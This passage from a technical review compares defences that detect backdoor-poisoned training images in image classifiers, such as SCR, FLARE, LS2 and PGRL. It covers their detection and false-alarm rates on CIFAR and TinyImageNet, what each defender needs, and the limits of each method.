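Against Adap-Blend, SCR found 98.6% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 99.8% on CIFAR-100 and 98.7% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, AGPD, an earlier detector based on activation gradients, found 97.0% and raised far fewer false alarms (0.2% compared with SCR's 3.6%). But it found none in three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE found 83.4% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images, although the experimenters had given it the target class and how many images were poisoned.

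The direction of the residual matters more than its length. When Yang and colleagues scored images by length instead, average detection fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. Giving each image its own baseline also helped. When all images in a class shared one baseline, the plain average of the trusted images, detection was 91% on CIFAR-10 but only 44% on TinyImageNet.

SCR's low false-alarm rates depend on finding the right class. The threshold is meant to flag about 1% of clean images, but when Yang and colleagues applied it to every class, it flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. They explain that SCR fits the direction u to the suspect images, so even clean suspects tend to score higher along it than the trusted images. The same bias should affect clean images in the target class. The average false-alarm rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 is about 1,000 images, and if they all come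 from the target class, SCR discards a fifth of that class's clean images.

Retraining on the remaining data reduced attack success to below 1%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. For the target class on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.0% after SCR, compared with 95.3% when the experimenters removed exactly the poisoned images.

The class check also limits SCR to attacks with a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class contains poison, so no class necessarily stands out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets for future work, whereas FLARE was designed to handle them.

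### What the defender needs

| Method | What the defender must have | Trusted images | Tests without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Training data | None | Yes, on two datasets |
| BARBIE | Trained model, including its internal layers | None | Yes, on clean models |
| LS2 | Training data and control of the training labels | None | Not in the main detection tests |
| PGRL | Training data and control of the training procedure | 10 per class | Not for detection |
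| SCR | Training data | 30 per class | Yes, on three datasets |

FLARE and SCR also require a network trained on the suspect data, but ordinary training is enough. SCR needs trusted images as well, and their number grows with the number of classes, from 300 for CIFAR-10 (0.6% of the training set) to 6,000 for TinyImageNet (6%). Someone has to verify these images by hand or obtain them from a source that the attacker could not reach.

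The evidence also varies in how much it depends on a fixed, distinct trigger. Guo and colleagues report PGRL's detection rates only for the patch and the faint pattern, which are both such triggers, and for Adap-Blend. They tested image-specific triggers only at a 5% poisoning rate and report only the resulting accuracy and attack success. Many of FLARE's best results also come from fixed triggers, although it did well in its designers' tests with triggers that vary from image to image. The evidence for LS2 and SCR is broader because both worked against image-specific triggers and Adap-Blend at low poisoning rates. SCR also found all the images poisoned by BAAT, an attack that edits an attribute of each image, even though poisoned and clean images overlapped in a plot of the original representations.

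FLARE, LS2, PGRL and SCR were tested only on attacks that alter the training examples themselves, not on attacks that plant a backdoor by relabelling genuine photographs that share a natural feature. SCR might detect ships relabelled as birds, because mixtures of trusted birds cannot reproduce a ship. LS2 and the label check in PGRL might have more difficulty detecting the attack of Xu and colleagues, because the network learned its false labels quickly and confidently.
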